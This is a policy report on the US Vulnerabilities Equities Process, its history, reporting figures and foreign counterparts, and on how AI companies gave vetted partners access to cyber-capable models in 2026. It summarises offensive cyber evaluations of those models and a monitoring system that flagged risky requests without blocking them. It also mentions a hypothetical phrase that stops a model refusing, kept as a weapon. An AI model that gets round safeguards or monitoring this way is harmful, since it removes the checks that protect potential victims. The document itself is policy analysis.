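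3. An agency that claims a stake has five business days to state whether it agrees with the recommendation.
4. If it disagrees, it has seven business days to seek consensus with the NSA and the secretariat. If the talks fail, the agencies draw up options for the Equities Review Board.
5. The board meets every month, or sooner if a case is urgent. Its members try to reach consensus and otherwise vote. The result is a preliminary decision.
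6. Any agency with a stake can contest that decision by notifying the secretariat. If none does, the decision becomes final.
7. If the decision is to disseminate, the NSA tells the program's maker, preferably within seven business days, or asks another agency to do so. It then checks whether the maker's response is good enough.

The software's maker could learn of a flaw in under three weeks if no agency wants to keep it secret. Disclosing a disputed flaw could take about two months, because the agencies may have to wait most of a month for the board to meet, and an agency that contests the vote would add further delay.

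The final step fills a gap in the 2010 policy, whose visible text never required anyone to tell the vendor, but it does not guarantee a repair. Joyce said that some companies had responded to reports of a flaw by saying customers should buy the next model, and others by calling the flaw a feature. In such cases Homeland Security can publish a warning, which may help the hospitals protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look.

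If the board restricts the information, it must review the case later. Mozilla noticed that Joyce spoke of a review every six months, while the charter allowed a year. Federal News Network reported that Joyce told an Aspen Institute audience the board sometimes returned to a case after one or three months, and that a decision to keep a flaw was "not a lifetime waiver". The charter contains only the one-year limit, so the faster reviews depended on the officials in charge.

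### Who sits on the board

Ten departments and agencies have seats:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber defence centre and the Secret Service
- the Energy Department
- the Defense Department, including the NSA, Cyber Command and the department's Cyber Crime Center
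- the Commerce Department
- the CIA

Other agencies can take part when they have a stake in a particular flaw. Homeland Security, which was only one of the "other participants" in 2010, gained a permanent seat. State represents diplomatic interests, Treasury represents the banks and Energy represents power systems. In the formal membership, departments that would rarely want to use a flaw themselves outnumber those that routinely hack.

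The members still depend heavily on the NSA, which provides the secretariat. The secretariat keeps records of all submitted flaws, circulates the submissions among the members and drafts the yearly reports. The White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, a post then held by Joyce, oversees the process.

### The criteria and the preference for disclosure

Joyce's four groups of stakes became the charter's four groups of criteria, which contain eight factors between them.

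| Group | Factors | What the board considers |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Threat, vulnerability, impact and mitigation | How widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, how likely others are to find or acquire the flaw, how severe the harm would be, and whether a patch would reach enough users |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational | Operational value and operational impact | What the flaw has yielded or could yield, against which targets, whether other means exist, and whether disclosure would expose sources or methods |
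| Commercial | Relations with industry | What happens if companies learn that the government knew |
| International | Relations with other countries | What happens if foreign governments learn the same |

The defensive group is much more detailed than Daniel's list of 2014. Its drafters plainly had WannaCry in mind, because the board has to estimate what share of users will install a patch and whether that protection outweighs the help the patch gives attackers, who can study it to work out the flaw. For a router that almost nobody updates, this could favour keeping the flaw secret.

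The charter gives the factors no numerical weights. It tells agencies to use rational and objective methods as far as possible and to consider how common a product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. Defense One (2017) reported that Joyce acknowledged the government had a long way to go in predicting which flaws criminals would use and which would cause the most havoc.

The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. That sounds stricter than the 2014 standard of "a clear national security or law enforcement need". But the charter sets no standard of proof, so the difference in practice depends on how much proof the board demands.

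In January 2020 the NSA reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft within weeks of finding it. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future said in Fox Business' *National Security Agency tips off Microsoft to major security flaw* that the 2017 changes were the likely reason. But the agency had also lost control of its EternalBlue hacking tool by then, and that alone might explain the decision.

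### The exceptions

The charter exempts flaws from the ordinary review if an agency cannot freely disclose them because of an agreement with a partner, such as a non-disclosure agreement with a company or an understanding with a foreign government. It also exempts flaws tied to certain sensitive operations. The agency keeps its own list of exempt flaws and reports them to the board's chair under detailed rules that remain classified.

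Mozilla understood Joyce to mean that the White House coordinator could veto an exception. If so, someone outside the agency can at least object. But the other members do not weigh these flaws the way they weigh other flaws.

The charter accepts restrictive agreements as a ground for exemption, so a flaw can still escape review the way the FBI's iPhone tool did. Schwartz and Knake had wanted to forbid agencies from signing such agreements. Under the charter, an agency that wants to keep a flaw out of the review has a reason to buy it on restrictive terms. The public cannot tell how often that happens.

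### The criticisms and the replies

When the charter came out, critics mainly objected that non-disclosure agreements could keep flaws out of the review, that the government would not publish how severe the retained flaws were, that the NSA had too privileged a position, and that the commitment to disclosure seemed half-hearted.

The best defence of the exceptions was Hennessey's earlier point that sellers would charge more or refuse to sell if agencies could not sign such agreements. That explains why some agreements exist, but not why the rules for exempting them must be secret or why the government could not publish a yearly count.

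The demand for severity ratings conflicted with concern about revealing secrets. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration will shine light on VEP with public charter*, Chris Inglis, the former NSA deputy director, said he supported publishing the raw number of flaws reviewed but not details such as the affected companies, because with enough context "it's pretty easy to put the puzzle together". A count of retained flaws by severity would not name companies, but it might still reveal something if the numbers are very small, which they may be. People familiar with the process put disclosures at more than 100 a year, and Joyce put the share disclosed at about 90%. If the government disclosed 100 flaws and those were 90% of the total, it kept about 11, close to Healey's estimate of fewer than ten a year. Neither Joyce's percentage nor the NSA's 91% measures how dangerous the retained flaws were.

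The Shostack + Friends Blog welcomed the charter but complained more broadly that, in the years before it, people without a security clearance could not evaluate the process and had to trust the officials who ran it. Joyce's answer was the promised yearly report, which would tell the public how many flaws were considered, disclosed and retained. He predicted that it would disprove talk of "massive stockpiles".

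Schwartz had argued in May that Homeland Security should lead the process because it could provide transparency "in ways that the NSA cannot". The charter's defenders could reply that the White House, not the NSA, runs the board. The NSA also has much of the technical knowledge that a secretariat needs. But Joyce relied on the yearly report to answer suspicions about stockpiles, and the NSA would draft that report. The charter also kept the 2010 rule that flaws in NSA-certified equipment and cryptography go to the NSA first.

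Richardson, a former critic of the process, was "very happy" that the charter made the presumption in favor of disclosure clear. Those who doubted the presumption also had a point, because anyone who persuades the board that an interest is overriding can set it aside, and outsiders don't see the argument.

### The case against disclosing more

Most critics wanted the government to disclose more flaws, or to prove that it already did. *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (Aitel and Tait, 2016) argued for the opposite. Dave Aitel had worked for the NSA and Matt Tait for GCHQ, its British counterpart, and they published it five days after the first Shadow Brokers leak.

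Besides doubting that rivals use the same flaws, Aitel and Tait argued that a disclosure can expose past operations. Suppose the NSA has used the login flaw to break into the foreign ministry, which keeps a record of all its network traffic. When the maker publishes a patch, the ministry's engineers can learn what the attack looks like and search the old records for it. They may find both the break-in and the spying software the NSA left behind, which may also be running elsewhere. Aitel and Tait therefore called the popular compromise of using a flaw briefly and then reporting it a "terrible idea".

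They also thought the defensive gain was small, because fixing one flaw at a time barely slows hackers who can find others, and most breaches in the United States need no zero-day. Meanwhile, the government loses the money it paid for the flaw and the work it put into turning it into a dependable exploit. They estimated that such an exploit takes about two years to put to full use. They thought that judging hundreds of flaws a year properly would require thousands of expert staff.

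They proposed setting goals instead of reviewing flaws case by case. For example, the Defense Department might get first claim on flaws in software common in Iran, while the government might aim to get Microsoft to fix the kinds of bugs a Chinese team was finding in Word. Aitel went further on the blog CyberSecPolitics (2020), arguing that fast-moving missions need blanket approval to use exploits, with the VEP review afterwards. That is the reverse of Healey's proposal that no agency should use a flaw until the board had approved keeping it.

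Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that Aitel and Tait had judged the process almost entirely by its effect on intelligence, when it exists to weigh other interests too. This criticism is fair, but it does not answer Aitel and Tait's factual claims. If rivals use different flaws, disclosing one does little to protect American hospitals, however much weight the board gives to the hospitals' interests. Joyce accepted a version of this claim, writing that American disclosures were unlikely to close the holes that adversaries exploit, but he still defended a process that discloses most flaws.

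EternalBlue weakens Aitel and Tait's case in one respect. Chinese or North Korean hackers might have found the flaw themselves, but the leak meant they did not need to. The overlap between countries' arsenals grows every time one country's tools leak. Aitel and Tait did allow for this. One of the few good reasons they gave for disclosure was that it gives a vendor time to patch when an agency suspects that its flaw has got out, and the NSA did roughly that in 2017. But the main lesson they drew from the August 2016 leak was that the government needs a deep reserve of flaws to replace the tools it loses, although a deeper reserve would also give a thief more to steal.

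### What the PATCH Act would have made law

Five days after WannaCry began, Representatives Ted Lieu and Blake Farenthold introduced the *Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act of 2017*, or PATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a Senate bill. The charter that followed in November adopted many of the same ideas, but it differs from the PATCH Act in who holds power and how binding the rules are.

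| | Charter | PATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Executive policy | Statute |
| Chair | White House | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Regular members | Ten departments and agencies | Homeland Security, Commerce, the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Flaws outside the review | Those covered by partner agreements or sensitive operations | Those an agency judges clearly fit to release |
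| Who tells the maker | The submitting agency or its delegate | Homeland Security |
| Deadlines for each case | One, five and seven business days | None |
| Review of retained flaws | At least yearly | "Periodic" |
| Outside checks | Classified report to Congress and a public summary | Reports to Congress with public versions, yearly inspector general reports, and review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |

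The bill's greatest strength was that it would have required every agency to submit any information it obtained about a flaw not publicly known to the board's process, with no exemption for non-disclosure agreements. But the FBI could still have argued, as it did over the iPhone tool, that it had no technical details to submit.

The bill lists eleven considerations, including the risk to people in foreign countries and whether the flaw is needed for a specific operation already under way, but gives none of them priority and states no default. The charter was stronger on that point. Under the bill, intelligence and law enforcement bodies would also have held four of the six permanent seats, although Homeland Security would have had the chair. Kevin Bankston of New America's Open Technology Institute, which campaigned for the bill, described it as putting into law a process "strongly weighted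 in favor of disclosing", but the text does not support that description.

Two former officials, Daniel and Schwartz, had practical concerns about the bill. Daniel noted that it gave the board no secretariat despite a heavy workload, and no clear way to settle disagreements. Under existing policy, disagreements could go up to the National Security Council. He also thought the agency that found a flaw was sometimes the best one to report it. Schwartz supported the oversight provisions but preferred an executive order to a statute, so that each president could adapt the process.

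Andi Wilson of the Open Technology Institute objected to that flexibility. In New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), Wilson warned that the administration or its successor could undo the new rules "with the stroke of a pen". Joyce thought the charter had covered the gaps that worried the bill's sponsors and that Congress had other things to legislate on. The House bill never left committee, as LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017) shows, so no statute required agencies to keep following the charter.

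## What the process has reported since 2018, and how other countries do it

Congress never made the charter law, but section 6720 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, passed in December 2019, requires the intelligence agencies to report on what they do under it. This is the only part of the VEP in statute, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day. The section does not require the agencies to hold a review.

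### What Congress learns and what the public learns

Each year the Director of National Intelligence must send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report with an unclassified appendix. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Reports on intelligence community participation in vulnerabilities equities process*, divides the information like this:

| Information about the previous year | Classified report to the committees | Unclassified appendix |
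|---|---|---|
| Flaws that agencies submitted for review | Required | Not required |
| Flaws the government disclosed to vendors or the public | Required | Required |
| Flaws left out of the review, by category | Required | Not required |
| Disclosed flaws that the government knows someone has patched | Not required | Required |
| Severity, votes and appeals | Not required | Not required |

The committees can estimate how many flaws stayed secret by subtracting the number disclosed from the number submitted. The public can't make this estimate because the law makes only the number disclosed public, although Joyce had promised that the public would see all three numbers.

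At first the law didn't require publication, so an unclassified appendix could stay in a committee's files. In March 2022, Congress made publication mandatory. The same act created a second yearly report, listed in the U.S. Code as *Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities procured by intelligence community*. A note in the Code gave the directors of the CIA and the NSA 90 days to submit the first one jointly. The second report may give lawmakers some information about the bought flaws that non-disclosure agreements keep out of the VEP.

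### The figures for fiscal 2023

Senator Ron Wyden published the first appendix in January 2025, after the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sent it over in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the VEP from October 2022 to September 2023. Agencies first submitted 29 of them that year, and the other 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years.

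The appendix lists the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is odd, since under the charter agencies are supposed to follow up on the flaws they report. Either agencies were skipping that step, or the results never reached the office that writes the report. Most vendors announce their patches, so someone with the list of 39 flaws could probably have checked most of them in a week.

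According to Zero Day, the government owed appendices going back to 2018 but had released only this one as of February 2025. It got little notice when it came out, so a later one could also have been released without much notice.

### How little a count of disclosures reveals

Officials had long said that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. The figure of 39 is not enough to check that claim, because the share also depends on how many flaws the board kept. The government disclosed 91% if the board kept 4 flaws that year, half if it kept 39, and a fifth if it kept 156.

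Even with complete figures, the disclosure rate depends on which flaws are counted. Suppose that agencies submitted 32 new flaws and the government disclosed 29 of them, while the board also reconsidered 50 flaws withheld in earlier years and released 10. One could truthfully report a disclosure rate of 91% for new flaws or 48% for all the flaws the board considered. If agencies had also acquired another 30 flaws that year on terms that exempted them from review, only 47% of the year's new flaws would have reached a vendor.

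The trend in disclosures is also unclear. In 2017, people familiar with the process said it led to more than 100 disclosures a year. If they were right, the number had fallen by more than 60% by fiscal 2023. Agencies may have found fewer flaws, kept more of them secret, exempted more from the process, or changed how they counted.

The 10 reconsidered flaws are more informative. The board reviews each flaw it has kept secret every year, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or a rival state are exploiting it. In that case, members have one business day to decide. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Zero Day that the board must have concluded at every earlier review of these 10 that the risk had not risen enough to stop using them.

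These figures also give a rough check on Healey's estimate that the government kept fewer than ten flaws a year after 2014. If 2023 was a typical year, the government was releasing 10 old flaws annually, and it presumably lost others when vendors fixed them unprompted. To keep its stock steady, it would have had to add more than 10 a year. That is somewhat above Healey's ceiling, but nowhere near enough to build a hoard of thousands. However, this is only one year of data, and the government may have released an unusually large number of old flaws in 2023.

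The appendix omits how long the 10 flaws had stayed secret and why the board changed its mind. If the board released them because other hackers had started using them, that would be valuable evidence about how often rivals find the same flaws, but it would not be if the agencies had simply finished with them.

### Britain's Equities Process

Britain runs a similar review, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published an outline of it in November 2018. GCHQ has the same two jobs as the NSA. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises British companies and public bodies.

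A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC considers each flaw first. Cases it cannot settle go to an Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC and which brings in other departments as needed. The NCSC's chief executive heads a committee that oversees both bodies, and can refer the hardest cases to GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary.

In Britain, as under the American charter, the default is to disclose a flaw. The published criteria cover what could be done to fix the flaw or limit the danger, how much the agencies need it for intelligence, and how much harm it could do in Britain if somebody else found it. For the missing length check in the hospitals' login program, the panel would ask whether the maker still issues patches, how useful the foreign ministry's files would be as intelligence, and how many British hospitals run the program.

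GCHQ exempts from review flaws in products that vendors no longer support, flaws in products built without security, and flaws that a partner country has already reviewed and shared. The last exemption avoids duplicate work. But the American process exempts flaws that come with an understanding with a foreign government, so a flaw that GCHQ found and passed to the NSA on such terms might be reviewed only in London, where nobody represents American hospitals.

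The British process gives defenders a stronger formal position than the American one, where the NSA provides the secretariat. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its chief executive judges the needs of colleagues who answer to the same director.

Britain also has an outside inspector. Regulations made in 2022 gave the job to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who already checked how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. The commissioner has no stake in the outcome and can see the cases, but reviews how the process works rather than retaking its decisions. The American charter has no such inspector, though the PATCH Act would have created one. GCHQ's outline contained no counts, so the British public started with even fewer figures than the single American page provided.

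China, Russia and Iran seem to have no known equivalent of the VEP. *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, uses them as examples in claiming that the United States is the only country with major cyber capabilities known to have such a process. That broader claim overlooks the process at Britain's GCHQ.

### China's 48-hour rule

China requires information to move in the other direction, from the maker to the government. Three government bodies issued the regulations in July 2021, and they took effect that September. A company must report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The regulations also restrict publication before a patch exists, and bar people from giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

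If a Chinese company made the hospitals' login program and one of its engineers noticed the missing length check on Monday morning, the company would have to tell the ministry by Wednesday morning. The patch might take weeks, and until it was released the state would hold a working zero-day that it had neither found nor bought.

In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used inside a vast number of programs, and followed the practice of coordinated disclosure by reporting it to the volunteers who maintain the software. The ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not also told the ministry promptly.

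The evidence that Chinese hackers exploit the reports is circumstantial. Microsoft observed in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days, and thought the new rule was a likely reason. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how reports to the industry ministry could reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers traced a particular flaw from a company's report to a break-in, and Chinese groups were also improving for other reasons.

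The rule still matters for the American board, which has to guess what rivals can find. If the NSA is keeping a flaw secret and a company covered by the regulations finds it in its own product, the Chinese government should learn of it within two days, whether or not Chinese intelligence was looking for it.

### The process in 2025 and 2026

Healey warned in Zero Day in early 2025 that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, could reverse the default, so that agencies kept flaws unless somebody gave a reason to disclose them. Under the reporting law, an intelligence agency must tell the committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides whether to submit a flaw. The requirement doesn't appear to cover changes in how the board weighs the flaws it receives, so a president might be able to drop the preference for disclosure without notifying the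 committees.

The 2017 charter apparently still stood in the spring of 2026. In May, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill, defined the VEP by citing the charter's date "or any successor document" and named no successor. It would cut reporting and briefing requirements from 18 other provisions of law but keep the VEP report. Staffing is harder to track because the reporting law doesn't cover it. The charter had put the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator in charge, but the White House abolished that post in May 2018, six months after Joyce released the charter.

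Section 710 of the bill would have the NSA's director assess whether the VEP can handle weaknesses in AI systems themselves, including ways to steal a model or get round its safeguards. For example, if the NSA discovered a phrase that made a company's model stop refusing requests, someone would have to decide whether to tell the company or keep the phrase for use against foreign users of the model. If the existing process proved inadequate and the public interest warranted review, the director would have 30 days to set up a process for such weaknesses within the VEP. The bill also raises the separate question of whether vendors would receive more notifications than they could handle.

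The other part concerns ordinary software flaws that AI finds. The NSA would have to brief the committees on how many there are, how the volume affects the VEP, and whether attackers' use of AI "materially alters the equity of disclosure". A secret flaw is worth less, and is more dangerous to keep, if an attacker with a good model can soon find it too. The section requires the NSA to consult the directors of the CIA and the FBI and lets it choose any others, so it would not have to consult Homeland Security, which would have to help the hospitals. In August the committee recommended passage in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

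The bill, the committee's report and the 2023 appendix contain no figure for how many AI-found flaws enter the VEP. Under the charter they should enter, because the test is whether a flaw is new and not publicly known, whatever tool found it. A flaw could conceivably be exempt if an agency finds it with a rented model and the contract restricts what the agency may share.

The volume of flaws could be a serious problem. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly update. The count shows how fast discovery has sped up, but it includes flaws of every kind from anyone who reports them, so the VEP's 39 can't be treated as a share of it. If the NSA's copy of Mythos found 200 zero-days in a brand of router, that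 would equal about five years of VEP disclosures at the 2023 rate. Each agency with a stake would have five business days to respond, or 40 flaws a day. The board could group similar flaws and decide on them together, though the charter's steps assume one submission at a time.

Rushing to fix flaws can also cause problems. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. The charter's drafters worried that users would install patches too slowly, but a board in late 2026 would also have to ask whether a vendor already dealing with hundreds of flaws can handle one more, and which of the flaws held by the government the vendor should fix first.

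In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to help AI find software flaws faster and to speed up ranking and patching them (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Patching can begin only after somebody has told the maker about the flaw, so if an intelligence agency finds it, the VEP decision still has to come first.

Private companies may make some of these decisions moot by finding the flaws themselves. Ball pointed out that Mythos could lead Microsoft to flaws that the US government had found and chosen not to report, and to flaws that rival states were already exploiting. American users would be safer but American spies would lose some access, a trade that Ball would "happily take". The NSA, which advises on who gets such models, might not accept that trade.

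By September, Healey and Daniel (2026), who both have long experience of the VEP, had argued in *After the Flood* that the coming mass of AI-found flaws demands changes to how the government decides which flaws to keep secret. In their subtitle, they called for "moving beyond" the process.

### What outsiders can check

The appendix shows that the VEP was producing decisions in fiscal 2023, an improvement for a process that lay dormant for its first few years. The 10 reconsidered flaws are also public evidence that the charter's reviews of kept flaws can end in release, which the NSA's percentages did not show.

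It is less certain that the board met every month. Under the charter, a flaw that no agency wants to keep goes to the maker without a board meeting, so all 29 first-time disclosures could have been undisputed from the start. If so, they are no evidence of how the board handles a conflict between the NSA and Homeland Security. The reconsidered flaws are better evidence that the board met, because reviewing them is its job.

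An aide to Senator Wyden told Zero Day that the public still cannot see how many decisions are unanimous, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many final decisions follow an appeal. Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which receives the classified reports, and the senator's office said those reports don't give the committees enough information for proper oversight either. That is plausible, because the statute requires the reports to include totals but not to explain how the board reached its decisions.

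Even with better reporting, the risk a flaw poses would be hard to estimate. Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that anyone has a reliable formula for it. Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers run a piece of code, but other firms build that code into medical devices, cash machines and industrial equipment without telling Microsoft. Homeland Security's count of hospitals that run the login program would likewise miss copies that suppliers had built into machines without saying so.

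## How AI companies decided who got cyber-capable models in early 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days in the preceding weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations that would be allowed to use it. The VEP could decide what the government did with a secret flaw, but no government board was responsible for deciding who could use a model that found such flaws.

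Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that they were most concerned by its ability to turn the flaws it found into exploits and combine those into a complete attack. The difficulty of developing exploits had long held attackers back. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws, and doing so takes experts a lot of time and money.

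Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for handling models that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos, that the policy had not required it to hold the model back. Anthropic therefore held Mythos back at its own discretion, and outsiders had no written rule to check the decision against.

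### What the tests measured

The best independent evidence of Mythos's ability came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had ever completed them all. Mythos averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

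The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack a small, weakly defended company network once it had a foothold there, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The finding is therefore more worrying for organizations with weak defenses, such as a rural hospital, than for Apple or Google.

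Mythos failed on AISI's second network, a simulated industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

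Anthropic's own tests included Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran Mythos on 35 of them, ten times each, and it solved every one every time. A perfect score mostly shows that the test has become too easy, and Anthropic said that Cybench was no longer very informative about its best models. AISI used harder challenges, and Mythos solved 73% of those at expert level. No model could solve any of the expert-level challenges before April 2025.

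A third test checked whether Mythos could turn known flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 had found many ways to crash the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave Mythos five attempts starting from each, 250 in all. An attempt succeeded if Mythos wrote an exploit that copied a secret file.

Mythos did far better than Opus 4.6, but almost all of its successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos still exploited others, for a total of four across both versions of the test. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so a success was not a complete attack on a real user.

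### How many of the flaws were real

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem.

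Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and hired security firms to check some of the results. These checks help show how often the model is wrong, which striking examples can't show. Anthropic published the figures on 22 May in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in severity | Number by 22 May |
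|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, nearly all by six outside firms | 1,752 |
| Real, according to the checkers | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

The reviewers confirmed that about nine in ten of the reported flaws existed, but more than a third of those they checked were less serious than Mythos had estimated or not real. An official deciding which flaws to handle first could not rely on the model's own ratings.

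VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, doubted that such a high share of the findings were real flaws after looking at Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects, but even more entries were withdrawn or duplicates. VulnCheck also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for moving data across the internet. Of the five findings Mythos had reported in curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms.

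Five findings are too few to overturn a review of 1,752. A duplicate can also be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so it counts against the model's originality rather than its accuracy. But Anthropic hired the reviewers and published only totals, so outsiders can't check much of this until it releases the details of individual flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called its refusal to release them a big problem and rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to carry out attacks, but they don't measure how well a model searches ordinary software for new flaws.

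### How Project Glasswing chose and equipped its partners

Anthropic gave access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device and chip makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also got access because they build or maintain critical software.

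Anthropic reasoned that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that runs Windows benefits without using Mythos. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it had ranked the candidates or how an organisation it had passed over could object. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

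The partners shared up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In return, partners had to limit their use of Mythos to cybersecurity and agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

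Anthropic's monitoring software sorted risky requests into three groups. The first contained uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a self-spreading program. The second contained uses that can be legitimate but could cause serious harm, such as exploit development. The third contained common security work, such as looking for flaws. The software flagged these requests but blocked none of them, because Anthropic did not want to obstruct defenders it trusted. The arrangement's safety therefore depended heavily on whom Anthropic picked and how well they protected their accounts.

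By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. In its update, the company said the number was low because many of the reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Schneier, commenting on the update, still found the number suspicious. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but VulnCheck's count of 202 fixes after five months suggests that the backlog did not clear quickly.

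Because of the delay, Anthropic held another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities in May that it rated high or critical but had not yet reported to the people who could fix them. Healey estimated that the whole US government held dozens of zero-days in 2016. The comparison is rough because his figure covers flaws that agencies had chosen to keep for their own use, while Anthropic intended to report all of its flaws as fast as it could. Until it reported them, though, a thief who broke into Anthropic's files could have used them.

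### OpenAI's case for vetting many users

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals who proved their identity through an automated check met fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. A few organisations got models with looser limits.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. The model's new abilities included examining finished software for flaws without the source code. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to replace case-by-case choices with objective criteria and increasingly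 automatic checks.

Suppose the hospitals' login program comes from a firm with 30 employees. Anthropic might never have thought to invite the firm, but one of its engineers could apply to OpenAI and use the model to find the missing length check. However, an identity check doesn't show whose software the engineer will examine. OpenAI acknowledged in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission.

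OpenAI addressed part of this risk by still blocking some requests from verified users, such as those for help stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. From June it also required individuals who used its most permissive models to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant sign-in methods. It warned that it might limit customers who did not let it keep records of their requests, since it could not see how they were using the model.

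OpenAI still relied partly on hand-picking. At first it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to a small group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and it had to choose who belonged in that group. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a source told Axios that OpenAI also planned to give a similar model to only a small set of companies (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

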